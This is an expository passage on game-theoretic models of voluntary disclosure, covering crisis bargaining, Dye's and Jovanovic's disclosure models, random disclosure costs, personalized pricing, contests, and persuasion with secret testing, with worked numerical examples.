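Even if two states cannot reveal what they know, they may be able to reach an agreement that does not depend on it. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, asked when some bargaining procedure could guarantee peace if either side can always reject a settlement and fight. They only had to consider procedures in which each side reports its private information and does best by reporting it truthfully, because under the revelation principle, any equilibrium outcome of any procedure is also the outcome of one of these.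 If none of them guarantees peace, no procedure does.

If both states know the odds of victory but not each other's costs of fighting, an arbitrator could divide the territory according to the odds. If state 1 would win with probability 0.6, it gets 0.6 of the territory. Fighting would give it 0.6 minus its costs, so it accepts the division whatever its costs are. State 2 accepts for the same reason, so neither has to reveal its costs.

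A procedure that guarantees peace must give every type of a state the same settlement on average. If more resolved types got more, less resolved types would imitate them, since doing so would carry no risk of war. Fey and Ramsay's result therefore confirms Fearon's claim that states have incentives to misrepresent their resolve, but rejects the further claim that these incentives must lead to war. States may still not choose a peaceful procedure. A state that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer may prefer to risk war, and it may have no reason to accept an arbitrator.

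Uncertainty about strength is harder to overcome. Suppose state 1's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and only state 2 knows the figure. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. State 1 expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, and the strongest type of state 2 expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A guaranteed peace would have to give state 1 at least 0.4 and every type of state 2 at least 0.7. That adds up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to divide, so no procedure can guarantee peace, however many rounds of talks or mediators it includes.

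If the two states' costs added up to at least 0.3, some procedure could guarantee peace. In this example, a take-it-or-leave-it offer guarantees peace only if the costs add up to at least 0.6, so between those totals, whether peace is guaranteed depends on how the states bargain. A third party could also prevent war by paying the shortfall, which is 0.1 with the original costs. But Fey and Ramsay's impossibility result assumes that any type can pass for any other. If state 2 could prove its strength, a settlement could give more to strong types without tempting weak ones to imitate them. For this kind of secret, the lack of proof can make it impossible to guarantee peace.

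Gartzke (1999) objects in *War Is in the Error Term* that private information cannot explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. States with secrets and reasons to bluff often remain at peace, so these conditions may be necessary for war but are not sufficient. A state's offer already takes into account what it knows about its opponent, so war depends on what the state does not know, which neither it nor an observer with the same information can predict.

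Gartzke illustrates this with Fearon's $100 game, in which each side has an even chance of winning a fight. State A's cost of fighting is $20, and only state B knows B's cost. Gartzke states that A's best offer is one that the average opponent would just accept, so that war and peace are equally likely, but this is not true in general. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, A's best offer to B is $35. B refuses if its cost is below $15, so war breaks out 30% of the time. If A's own cost were $40, it would offer $45, and the chance of war would fall to 10%.

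Gartzke's main point still holds after the correction, because A still cannot tell whether it faces an opponent that will refuse. But the theory can predict that wars will be rarer when fighting would harm A more, and Gartzke accepts that researchers can identify conditions that make war less likely. He also accepts that someone who knew what each side was hiding might be able to predict a particular war.

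## Uncertain possession and costly disclosure

Even when proof is possible, a seller's silence can be hard to interpret. The seller may have no evidence, or producing it may cost more than it would bring in. In the argument for unraveling, neither reason applies, so a seller that shows nothing must be hiding bad news. Economists modeled these two reasons separately in the 1980s, and a 2026 paper combines them.

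In the basic example below, a seller's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A seller that discloses proves its exact quality.

### Sellers with nothing to show

Managers often withhold information, such as their forecasts of annual earnings, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) tries to explain why. In its best-known model, investors do not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is uninformed or withholding bad news, so informed managers disclose only some of what they know.

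Suppose a seller has no information with probability q, and an informed seller discloses if its quality is at least t. A silent seller is then either ignorant, with average quality, or informed, with quality below t. Buyers pay it

[qE[x] + (1 − q) ∫₀ᵗ x f(x) dx] / [q + (1 − q)F(t)],

where E[x] is the average quality, f is the density of quality and F(t) is the chance that quality is below t. An informed seller discloses whenever its quality is above this price, so in equilibrium the price must equal t. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows that the condition then simplifies to

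q(E[x] − t) = (1 − q) ∫₀ᵗ F(x) dx.

The left side is what ignorant sellers lose because buyers pay them t instead of the average quality. The right side is what informed sellers gain by hiding. The two are equal because buyers pay the right amount on average. As t rises, the left side falls, reaching zero when t equals the average quality, while the right side grows from zero. Exactly one threshold therefore satisfies the equation, and it is below the average.

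In the example, F(x) = x, so the integral is t²/2. If half of all sellers are ignorant, the condition becomes 1/2 − t = t²/2, which gives t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. An informed seller whose item is worth 0.3 stays silent and gets 0.41. Ignorant sellers also get 0.41, although their items are worth 0.5 on average.

For other values of q, the threshold in this example is √q / (1 + √q).

| Chance that a seller is ignorant | Informed sellers hide below | Share of all sellers that stay silent | Share of silent sellers that are hiding something |
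|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |

A small chance that a seller is uninformed protects many more sellers than are actually uninformed. When only 1% of sellers are uninformed, nine in ten of those who stay silent are hiding something. Buyers know this, but they cannot assume the worst of any particular silent seller, who may be uninformed. They are not being gullible, since Smith notes that the equilibrium price they pay silent sellers is the lowest that any disclosure rule could produce.

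Outside news can reveal that sellers were withholding information. Suppose half of all sellers are ignorant and buyers unexpectedly learn that a silent seller's quality is at most 0.5. Buyers now value a silent seller at only 0.21, so an informed seller of quality 0.3 that had stayed silent will now disclose. Jung and Kwon pointed out that when managers respond to bad news by showing that things are not as bad as investors fear, investors can infer that the managers had been withholding information.

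### Sellers that must pay for proof

Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982) and a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia study the other reason a seller might not disclose. In both models, buyers know that the seller is informed, but disclosure costs the seller an amount c, which could be an auditor's fee or the profit lost when competitors learn something useful.

A seller of quality x gets x − c by disclosing. The seller at the threshold must do equally well by staying silent, so

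t − c = E[x | x < t].

In the example, the average quality below t is t/2, so t = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, the lowest fifth of sellers stay silent and each gets 0.1, though some of their items are worth more. A seller of quality 0.15 would like buyers to know its quality, but would have only 0.05 left after paying for proof. In Dye's model, by contrast, buyers pay every informed seller that stays silent more than its item is worth.

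Sellers as a group gain nothing from the money they spend on proof. The average price is 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses. Disclosure costs 0.1 and 80% of sellers disclose, so sellers lose 0.08 on average. Smith concludes that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Without such a commitment, it will want to disclose if its news turns out to be good.

Jovanovic found that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, and proposed that the government subsidise sales without disclosure instead of making disclosure compulsory. In the example, paying 0.05 to every silent seller would raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 and save a tenth of sellers the cost of proof. Jovanovic advised caution because this conclusion seemed to depend on the assumption that sellers cannot lie. Smith added that if disclosure is costly because it helps other firms, society may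 gain even though the disclosing company loses.

The cost of disclosure may also fall with time, as the information becomes less useful to competitors. If the cost fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the threshold would drop from 0.2 to 0.1, and a seller of quality 0.15 would disclose only then. Christina Zhu suggests in slides on Verrecchia's paper that this could help explain delays in companies' accounts.

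### Which excuse is at work?

When disclosure has a fixed cost, the lowest value a company will disclose is higher than the market price it would get by staying silent, and the difference equals the cost. The two are equal if disclosure is free and companies can withhold news only because investors don't know whether they have any. Cheynel and Liu-Watts (2020), in *A simple structural estimator of disclosure costs*, used this to estimate a company's disclosure cost from how often it discloses and the average and worst news it discloses.

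In the example with a disclosure cost of 0.1, 80% of sellers disclose, and their quality averages 0.6, with a minimum of 0.2. Since the average over all sellers is 0.5, silent sellers must average (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.1. The cost is the lowest disclosed quality minus the silent sellers' average, or 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. In the example where half of sellers are ignorant, the same calculation gives a cost of zero.

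In an earlier paper, *A Back-of-the-Envelope Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, Liu-Watts (2016) found positive costs for about two in ten of the companies that had published at least one earnings forecast. The median cost in this group was about 2% of the previous year's assets. Cheynel and Liu-Watts found higher estimated costs where companies faced more actual or potential competition.

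When a company blacks out parts of a contract before filing it with the regulator, it clearly has the information, so Smith attributes its silence to disclosure costs. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation when a drug company running a clinical trial is silent, because outsiders do not know when the results will arrive and a patent may protect the company from competitors. Smith finds it harder to explain a missing earnings forecast by ignorance, since a company almost certainly knows something useful about its own earnings.

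Uncertainty about quality also affects the two excuses differently. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, widening the range of quality from 0 to 1 to 0 to 2 would leave the disclosure threshold at 0.2, so the share of sellers who stay silent would fall from a fifth to a tenth. When the excuse is ignorance, the threshold doubles along with the range, so the same share of sellers discloses.

### One cost that varies

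Both models predict that nobody discloses news below some threshold, yet companies often publish bad news. A fixed cost is easy to add to the equation for Dye's model, but the two excuses then remain separate forces, and the equation does not easily allow for costs that vary. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, wrote that the field had no unifying theory. Bertomeu and colleagues propose one in *Random Disclosure Costs*, in which each sender has its own cost of disclosure and only the sender knows it. If P is the price of silence, a sender with value x and cost c discloses when x − c is at least P. Buyers must correctly estimate the average value of those that do not, so

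P = E[x | x < P + c].

If every agent has the same disclosure cost, this is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If each agent's cost is either zero or infinite, it is Dye's model, because an agent with no evidence, like one with an infinite cost, cannot disclose. If the cost is zero for everyone, unraveling follows.

In intermediate cases, some senders may disclose bad news while others withhold better news. Suppose that in the example half of sellers can prove their quality for free and the other half must pay 0.2. A seller who stays silent then receives a price of about 0.14. Sellers with free proof disclose if their quality is above 0.14, and the others disclose only if it is above 0.34, so a seller of quality 0.2 may disclose while one of quality 0.3 stays silent.

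The average cost in this example is 0.1, as before, but 24% of sellers now stay silent instead of 20%. When quality is uniform and costs are low enough that the best sellers always disclose, P equals the square root of the average squared cost. Spreading costs out without changing their average therefore raises P, the price a silent seller receives, and makes silence more common. Bertomeu and colleagues find the same effect with normally distributed costs if the average cost is low enough or costs are uncertain enough.

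### Full disclosure at a price

A fixed disclosure cost c keeps some sellers silent only if some threshold t exceeds the average value below it by exactly c. In the uniform example, this gap is t/2, which shrinks to zero as t falls, so even a tiny cost keeps a few of the worst sellers silent.

The gap does not shrink if very bad outcomes are common enough. Bertomeu and colleagues give the example of the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and has more extreme values than the normal distribution. In their version, the gap is exactly 1 at every threshold up to zero and larger above it. Suppose disclosure costs 0.5 and every seller below −3 stays silent. The silent sellers are worth −4 on average. A seller just below −3 would get about −3.5 by disclosing, so it discloses, and the same happens at every lower threshold. No group of sellers can stay silent together unless the cost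 is at least 1.

If values cannot fall below zero, full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever no seller's disclosure cost exceeds the value of its item. Buyers can then deter silence by assuming that a silent seller's item is worthless. In the uniform example, a fixed fee of 0.1 violates this condition because it exceeds the value of an item of quality 0.05. A fee of 30% of the item's value meets the condition, and full disclosure is then also the only equilibrium, because at any positive price for undisclosed items, those items would be worth less on average than buyers paid.

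The same arithmetic appears in George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. An owner who keeps a car gets a payoff that depends on its true quality, as does a seller who discloses, while all owners who sell get the same price. If quality is uniformly distributed and owners value their cars at 70% of what fully informed buyers would pay, no car is sold. This collapse of trade corresponds to full disclosure in the disclosure model.

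Bertomeu and colleagues also show that sellers who cannot afford proof could reveal their quality by publicly wasting money. If proof costs 0.1, a seller of quality 0.06 could waste 0.06, and buyers could take the amount wasted as the seller's quality. The seller would be left with nothing, but wasting a different amount would not leave it with more. Every seller's quality would then be public. This outcome seems unlikely because sellers who cannot afford proof would do better if they all stayed silent and each got 0.1, and Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would naturally settle on it.

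### Several equilibria

At some disclosure costs, how much sellers disclose depends on what buyers expect. Suppose items are worth 0.5 on average and 1 at most, and the disclosure fee is 60% of the item's value. If buyers assume that silent sellers have worthless items, every seller discloses. If buyers assume that silent sellers have average items, they pay 0.5 for an undisclosed item. Even the best seller prefers this to the 0.4 left after disclosing, so nobody discloses. The buyers' assumption is correct in both cases.

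Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a fixed disclosure cost of 3 and two kinds of company. A third of companies have a typical value of about 2.7, and the rest about 7.4. There are three equilibria, in which buyers price a silent company at about 2.9, 3.7 and 5.8. At the lowest price, most of the better companies disclose, so buyers are right to think that silent companies are mainly the worse ones. At the highest price, most companies of both kinds stay silent. In the middle equilibrium, a higher cost leads to more disclosure, so it is hard to generalize about the effect of costs.

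To choose among equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues adapt a test that Joseph Farrell devised for cheap talk. Suppose buyers are in the equilibrium where silent companies get the lowest price, and a silent company asks them to treat its silence as they would in the equilibrium where silent companies get the highest. The companies that gain from this request are the same ones that would stay silent at the higher price, so buyers who grant it pay the right amount on average. The test therefore rejects every equilibrium except the one with the highest price for silent companies. It selects full disclosure only when no equilibrium with silence exists, and it restores the usual conclusion that higher costs reduce disclosure. Smith proves that when the cost is fixed, companies are never worse off in the equilibrium with less disclosure. The test's prediction still depends on buyers accepting the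 companies' argument.

This problem does not arise in Dye's model. Disclosure is free, so sellers' average payoff always equals the average quality. A second equilibrium with a higher price for silent sellers would raise the average payoff, which is impossible.

### Estimates from company forecasts

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated the random-cost model with 19,060 annual observations of companies, some of which had published a forecast of the next year's earnings per share. They measured news as the difference from what analysts expected, in units of the standard deviation of earnings per share. Because they could not see what silent managers knew, they estimated how the chance of a forecast depended on the earnings that companies later reported.

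Whether a company published a forecast depended only weakly on how its earnings compared with analysts' expectations. The estimates imply that a company whose earnings matched expectations had published a forecast about 34% of the time. The figure is 38% for earnings one standard deviation above expectations and 30% for earnings one standard deviation below. If every company had the same known disclosure cost, the model would predict a relationship about eight times as steep. The model therefore fits the data only if costs vary a great deal. The estimated average cost is 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04, while managers' expectations have a standard deviation of only 0.65.

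The "cost" in these estimates is anything that makes a manager less willing to publish a forecast, including having no forecast to publish, and not a sum of money that the company spends. It can be negative if the manager fears a lawsuit for staying silent. If costs are normally distributed, the estimates imply that the cost is negative about a third of the time. The estimates also rely on the assumption that costs are unrelated to the news. Without this assumption, the data rule out a correlation between costs and news below about −0.15 but cannot otherwise determine it, and the estimated cost changes with the correlation assumed.

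*How often do managers withhold information?* (Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, 2020) estimates a model in which managers may lack information, and those who lack it one year are more likely to lack it the next. Managers lacked information 35% of the time, and informed managers withheld it 17% of the time. By these estimates, about 11% of all managers were withholding information. They made up 24% of the managers who stayed silent, and the rest had nothing to disclose.

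*Random Disclosure Costs* argues that ignorance is not the only excuse for silence, because managers often stay silent before mildly good results, which an informed manager in Dye's model would disclose. This is weak evidence, since the data don't distinguish an informed manager who stayed silent from an uninformed one whose company later did well. The data also include forecasts of very bad news, which are harder to reconcile with Dye's model, because an informed manager in that model always hides news below a threshold.

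### Information that is out of date

A sender may also want to hide how old its information is. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) studies forecasters who have each accurately observed a changing quantity, such as a borrower's creditworthiness, but on different dates. The quantity tends to return to a long-run average. A client wants an accurate forecast but cannot see how old a forecaster's observation is, though the forecaster can pay to certify the observation's age.

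In their numerical example, a current observation is worth 1 to the client and loses 36% of its remaining value each period. Observations one to six periods old are therefore worth about 0.64, 0.41, 0.26, 0.17, 0.11 and 0.07. If certification costs 0.10, a forecaster whose observation is six periods old will never pay to certify it. Reducing the cost to 0.01 only raises this limit to eleven periods. Since an observation can be any age, any positive cost leaves some forecasters silent, and full disclosure is impossible.

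The exact cutoff depends on how often forecasters update. The table gives the equilibria for a cost of 0.10.

| Chance of a new observation each period | Oldest age that forecasters certify | Share of forecasters that certify |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 41% |
| 25% | 3 or 4 | 68% or 76% |
| 50% | 2 or 3 | 88% or 94% |

When forecasters update more often, silent forecasters are more valuable on average, so fewer ages of observation are worth certifying. More forecasters still certify, because more of them have fresh information. Two rows have two equilibria because the decision to certify here also depends on what clients expect. If clients expect forecasters with four-period-old observations to certify, silence is worth less, and those forecasters do better by certifying.

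Old observations also lead to similar forecasts, since every forecaster falls back on the long-run average. Shrestha and colleagues warn that agreement among forecasters may then reflect shared ignorance. They apply this warning to lenders that rely on old credit records and to groups of AI agents that retrieve information at different times. They suggest recording when each observation was made. Some institutions already avoid relying on voluntary certification. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set age limits on several kinds of borrower documents and require lenders to update older ones.

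Full disclosure is impossible here because the quantity tends to return to its average. If it wandered without this tendency, each extra period would reduce an observation's value by the same amount, 0.36 in this example. With a 25% chance of updating and a cost of 0.10, the forecaster with the most recent observation in any silent group would gain by certifying it, however old it was.

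## When being known brings no gain

A sender may stay silent even when proof is free and the receiver knows the sender has it. This happens when the receiver sets the terms after seeing the proof and can practice what economists call surplus extraction, giving the sender the least they would accept and keeping the rest of the agreement's value. The sellers in the earlier examples didn't face this because buyers paid them what they proved their items were worth.

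### A buyer facing a monopolist

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019) study the reverse case, in which the buyer holds the secret. A single seller has a product that costs nothing to make. A buyer values it at v, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the buyer knows v. The buyer can prove facts about v, for instance by sharing personal data. The seller then names a price, which the buyer accepts or refuses.

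If buyers disclose nothing, a price of p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. The seller's best price is 1/2, so half of buyers go without a product they value, even though it costs nothing to make. A buyer who proves their exact value v has to pay v, so they gain nothing from the purchase.

Suppose buyers must either prove their exact value or stay silent, much as a website visitor may have to accept all tracking or none. Being able to prove their value never helps any buyer. Buyers who value the product at more than the price for silent buyers stay silent, because the seller would charge them their full value if they proved it. If the price for silent buyers were some p below 1/2, the seller could raise it to 1/2 and earn at least 1/4 from them, which is more than the p(1 − p) it earns at p. That price is therefore at least 1/2, and it can be higher. In one equilibrium,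 the seller assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 1 and charges 1, so all buyers prove their values and none gains anything.

Buyers do better if they can prove that their value lies in a range without proving the exact value. Suppose buyers with values below 1/2 prove only that their values are below 1/2. The seller then charges them 1/4, because their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2. Buyers with values between 1/4 and 1/2, who bought nothing before, now buy at a price below their value. Buyers with values above 1/2 cannot prove the same thing, so the seller can tell who they are, but its best price for them is still 1/2. Nobody is worse off, and the seller makes more sales. Buyers with values below 1/4 can in turn prove that their values are below 1/4, which lowers their price to 1/8, and so on.

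| What buyers prove | Buyers' average gain | Seller's average revenue | Average value lost through missed sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Their exact value | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| "Below 1/2", if true | 0.156 | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| "Below 1/2", "below 1/4" and so on | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 |

These groups don't unravel, because the buyer with the most reason to leave a group gains nothing by leaving. In the group with values from 1/2 to 1, that buyer has a value of 1/2 and would pay 1/2 either way. The seller has already set the price low enough to keep this buyer, which benefits the others in the group.

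Competition can make exact proof useful again. In an example with two sellers at opposite ends of a line, each charges 2 if buyers disclose nothing. A buyer close to one seller can prove their location to the distant seller alone. That seller cuts its price to zero to try to win the sale, and the nearby seller, which knows only that the buyer is close, charges 1.

### Almost anything can be an equilibrium

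Ali and colleagues turned the pricing example into a general theorem in *From Design to Disclosure*. It has three assumptions:

- The sender never strictly gains by proving its exact type. Let a*(θ) be the receiver's action when it knows that the type is θ, and let a be its best action under any belief that doesn't rule θ out. A sender of type θ must like a at least as much as a*(θ).
- Every message has a worst-case type, which no other type that could send the message wants to pass for. For a buyer, this is the highest value that the message allows.
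- Types are spread continuously, and a slight change in the receiver's beliefs is enough to settle a tie between its best actions.

The theorem compares voluntary disclosure with information design, in which the sender, before knowing its own type, commits to a rule for what the receiver will learn. The rule may be random, so the same type can produce different messages. Ali and colleagues proved that for any pair of average payoffs that some rule can achieve, voluntary disclosure has an equilibrium with payoffs as close to that pair as one likes.

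The first of the proof's two steps covers rules that sort types into separate groups and tell the receiver only the sender's group. Senders can produce the same outcome voluntarily by proving their group. If a sender shows anything else, the receiver assumes the worst-case type. The second assumption implies that the sender then gets no more than it would from full disclosure, and the first implies that full disclosure is no better for the sender than proving only its group.

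The second step deals with random rules. A sender would follow one voluntarily only if it was indifferent between the messages. If types are continuous, a rule without randomness can imitate the random one by cutting the range of types into very thin slices and assigning neighbouring slices to different groups. The receiver then learns almost the same thing.

When there are only a few types of buyer, disclosure can fail to benefit them. Suppose buyers value a product at 1 or 3, with equal probability. Without disclosure, the seller charges 3. A rule could group all the low-value buyers with a randomly chosen half of the high-value ones. The seller would then be willing to charge this group 1, because only a third of its members would buy at 3. But if high-value buyers could choose, they would all join the group with the lower price, and the seller would go back to charging 3. Buyers therefore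 gain nothing in any equilibrium.

In the example with values from 0 to 1, the seller must earn at least 1/4 per buyer, since it could ignore the disclosures and charge everyone 1/2. Buyers cannot lose, and the two sides' average gains total at most 1/2. By the theorem, any division within these limits is close to some equilibrium, so buyers' average gain can be anything from 0 to almost 0.25. The top of this range is above the 0.167 in the table because buyers no longer have to name a single interval. Some might prove that their value is "about 0.4 or about 0.8". If the two values are equally common among them, the seller earns about 0.4 per buyer at either price, and may as well charge them all 0.4.

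The theory therefore doesn't predict how much senders will disclose. Ali and colleagues tried to narrow the range of possible outcomes with a test proposed by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, in which the sender gets a tiny bonus for telling the whole truth. With the bonus, buyers who would otherwise buy nothing prove their values and buy, so no sale is missed. But buyers' average gain can still be anything from 0 to almost 0.25.

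If a single insurer knew an applicant's exact risk, it would offer a policy the applicant found barely better than none. Letting applicants show genetic test results could help them a great deal if they showed only part of what they knew, but it could also lead to an equilibrium where they had to show everything. In 2008, the US Congress barred health insurers from basing contracts on genetic tests. Whether applicants are better off under such a ban depends on which equilibrium would have arisen without it.

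One party can extract another's gains without any money changing hands. Suppose a legislature wants the largest possible programme, while a president with a veto prefers a size of 3 and dislikes a programme that is too large as much as one that is too small by the same amount. If the current size is 0 and the legislature knows the president's preference, it proposes 6, which the president likes no better than 0. A president who expects this has no reason to reveal the preferred size.

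In a 2026 revision of the paper, Ali and colleagues emphasise a more hopeful implication. When the receiver has the bargaining power, proof can strengthen the sender's position, because partial disclosure can win better terms than silence or full disclosure.

### Silence and war in the territory dispute

In the territory dispute, a strong state 2 gets 0.6 whether it fights or proves its strength. If proof is free, but both types of state 2 stay silent and state 1 makes the risky offer of 0.2, this is an equilibrium only if neither type would get more by proving its type.

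| | Stays silent | Proves its type |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state 2 | Accepts 0.2 | Accepts 0.2 |
| Strong state 2 | Fights and expects 0.6 | Accepts 0.6 |

Neither type gains by disclosing. State 1 learns nothing from silence, so it still prefers the risky offer. Silence followed by war is therefore an equilibrium, even though a free proof would have prevented the war. The theorem doesn't cover a dispute with only two types, but the first step of its proof applies because both types here belong to one silent group.

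In another equilibrium, a strong state proves its strength and state 1 treats silence as weakness. Only state 1 is better off than in the equilibrium with silence, so the side that has to disclose gains nothing.

Because the strong state is exactly indifferent, a very small change can decide whether it discloses. If providing proof lowered its payoff by 0.01, it would get 0.59 by disclosing and would never do so. If it gained 0.01 from disclosing, it would always disclose. State 1 would rather offer a strong opponent 0.61 and keep 0.39 than fight and get 0.2. But once it has seen the proof, it has no reason to offer more than 0.6, so the strong state can't count on the extra 0.01 unless state 1 has committed to it in advance.

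The indifference also depends on who makes the offer. If state 2 made it and had proved it was strong, it could demand 0.8, because state 1 would expect only 0.2 from a war. Without proof, a strong state 2 couldn't be sure of getting 0.8, since a weak one would make the same demand. A strong state with some chance of making the offer would therefore want to disclose. In the pricing example, by contrast, a buyer who could name the price would offer almost nothing regardless of what the seller knew.

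DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude instead that all types are revealed in this dispute, because a strong state able to prove its strength without exposing a weakness "prefers to do so". But in their own analysis, the strong state's expected payoff from war equals the offer it receives after revealing its strength, so it has no strict preference, and full disclosure is not the only equilibrium. Their main theorem does not rely on this point, but it affects their view that conditional disclosure becomes irrelevant when a state can safely prove its strength, because the two states could still end up in the equilibrium with silence and war.

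### A contest in which disclosure hurts

In some settings, disclosing makes the sender strictly worse off. In *Information Sharing in Contests*, Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015) study two firms that compete for a prize, such as a public contract or the lead in a research race. The firm that spends more wins, but neither gets its money back. Each firm knows what the prize is worth to itself, but knows only that its value to the other firm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

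If neither firm discloses, a firm with value s spends s²/2 in equilibrium. To see why, suppose it spends as if its value were z. It then outspends every rival with a value below z, so it wins with probability z and expects

sz − z²/2.

The firm's expected profit is greatest when z = s, where it equals s² − s²/2 = s²/2. For example, a firm with a value of 0.6 spends 0.18, wins 60% of the time and has an expected profit of 0.18.

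If this firm alone proves its value, s, a rival can drop out when its own value is low and otherwise adjust its spending. The firm has to make its spending unpredictable, because the rival would narrowly outbid any amount it could foresee. In equilibrium, the firm does no better than it would by spending almost nothing and winning only when the rival drops out. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formulas in the 2010 working paper by Kovenock and colleagues imply that a rival with a value below e^(−1/s) drops out, which gives the firm an expected profit of s × e^(−1/s).

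| Value of the prize to the firm | Expected profit if neither firm discloses | Expected profit if it alone discloses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.113 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.368 |

Disclosing a high value scares off some rivals, but in this example the firms with the highest values lose the most by disclosing. No type therefore has a reason to disclose first, so unraveling does not start.

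A firm also does better by staying silent if its rival discloses, so neither will share information voluntarily. If both agreed to disclose, their expected profits would not change. Each would spend about 0.139 on average instead of 0.167, but this saving would be offset because the firm that values the prize less would sometimes win. When both stay silent, they spend a combined average of a third of a unit to win a prize worth two thirds to the winner. An agreement tied to disclosure could avoid most of this spending.

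A pact to share information would hurt the firms if the prize were worth the same to both and each had only part of the information about its value, such as a separate estimate of future demand. Both could expect some profit if they kept their estimates private. Once they pooled them, they would compete until their expected spending equalled the value of the prize, leaving no profit.

Most of this analysis assumes that firms choose whether to share before they learn their values. Kovenock and colleagues found that if firms choose afterwards, silence is still an equilibrium, but so is full disclosure. In the full-disclosure equilibrium, each firm assumes that a silent rival values the prize exactly as much as the firm itself does, and spends so aggressively that the rival gains nothing by staying silent. Firms are then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If a firm expects its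 rival to stay silent, it strictly prefers silence whenever its own value is above zero.

### Does the sender gain by committing in advance?

A company that has to pay for proof would like to commit in advance to silence. When proof is free, commitment can instead help a sender by letting it mix good and bad cases in proportions it would not stick to later.

The standard example, by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Suppose the prosecutor could commit to recommending conviction for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge would hear this recommendation in 60% of cases. Half of those defendants would be guilty, so the judge would convict them all.

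Titova and Zhang (2025) show in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that the rule fails if the prosecutor learns the truth first and then decides what to prove. The prosecutor would want to use the message that leads to conviction for every innocent defendant, so the judge would stop believing it and convict only the guilty 30%.

The difficulty comes from the random treatment of innocent defendants. Titova and Zhang consider receivers with a limited number of possible actions and senders who always prefer a higher one. They prove that such a sender can get its commitment payoff, the most it could expect if it could commit, whenever some best rule leads to one definite action in each situation and never gives the sender less than full disclosure would. If no best rule does both, the sender gets less than its commitment payoff.

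When the receiver has only two actions and the sender's information varies continuously, a rule of this kind always exists. Suppose a seller's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a buyer buys only if the expected quality is at least 0.6. The seller's best rule is to reveal only whether quality is above 0.2, because the average above that point is 0.6. This rule produces a sale 80% of the time. Sellers can follow it without commitment, because those above 0.2 can prove it and make the sale, while those below cannot. In another equilibrium, the buyer is more sceptical and buys only from sellers who prove a quality of at least 0.6, so commitment could still help by ruling that equilibrium out.

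The second condition fails for a seller who dislikes risk and whose price equals expected quality. Before learning the quality, this seller would like to commit to silence and receive the average price for certain. But a seller who then learns that the quality is high would rather prove it, and unraveling follows.

A promise to publish a test result may also be worth little if the sender can run other tests in secret. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) was motivated by drug companies, which register some trials in advance but can run more after a drug is approved. It cites a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to report results to the American regulator within one year. Only about 41% met that deadline.

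In the model, the sender commits to a first test and publishes the result. It may then run more tests and show only the results it likes, and the receiver doesn't know how many it can run. The main example can be recast with a drug company as the sender and doctors as the receiver. The drug has a 20% chance of being good. Doctors prescribe it to nobody if they think this chance is below one third, to some patients if it is between one third and two thirds, and to everyone if it is higher. These responses are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the company, respectively.

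The company's best first test passes every good drug and half of the bad ones. A drug that passes has a one-third chance of being good, which is just enough for doctors to prescribe it to some patients. Since 60% of drugs pass, the company expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. With a fully revealing test, it would expect only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.

But after a pass, the company is tempted to run a conclusive second test in secret and publish the result only if the drug is good. When a drug has passed the first test but has no second result, doctors who expect this behavior put its chance of being good below one third and stop prescribing it. If doctors think there is an even chance that the company can run one more test, the company's expected payoff is below 1.2 in every equilibrium.

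Dai and colleagues show that the problem can persist when the company might be able to run many further tests. A company that can run one more test than another could do everything the other does, then run a conclusive test and publish the result only if it helps. If the company's average payoff were close to 1.2, each extra test would have to raise its payoff by at least a fixed amount. With enough possible numbers of tests, these increases would add up to more than the highest payoff available, so the average payoff can't be close to 1.2.

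A prosecutor who can commit to a first investigation has no reason to run further tests in secret, because more evidence cannot improve the result once the judge is willing to convict, and there is no evidence of guilt to find once the judge is certain of innocence. Secret tests undermine a commitment only if the sender could still gain by proving more after the first result.

The drug company's difficulty also disappears if doctors know exactly how many further tests it can run, even if that number is large. For example, if they know it can run three, it can run three tests that reveal nothing and publish them all, which proves it has no hidden results.

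## When disclosure can be used against the discloser

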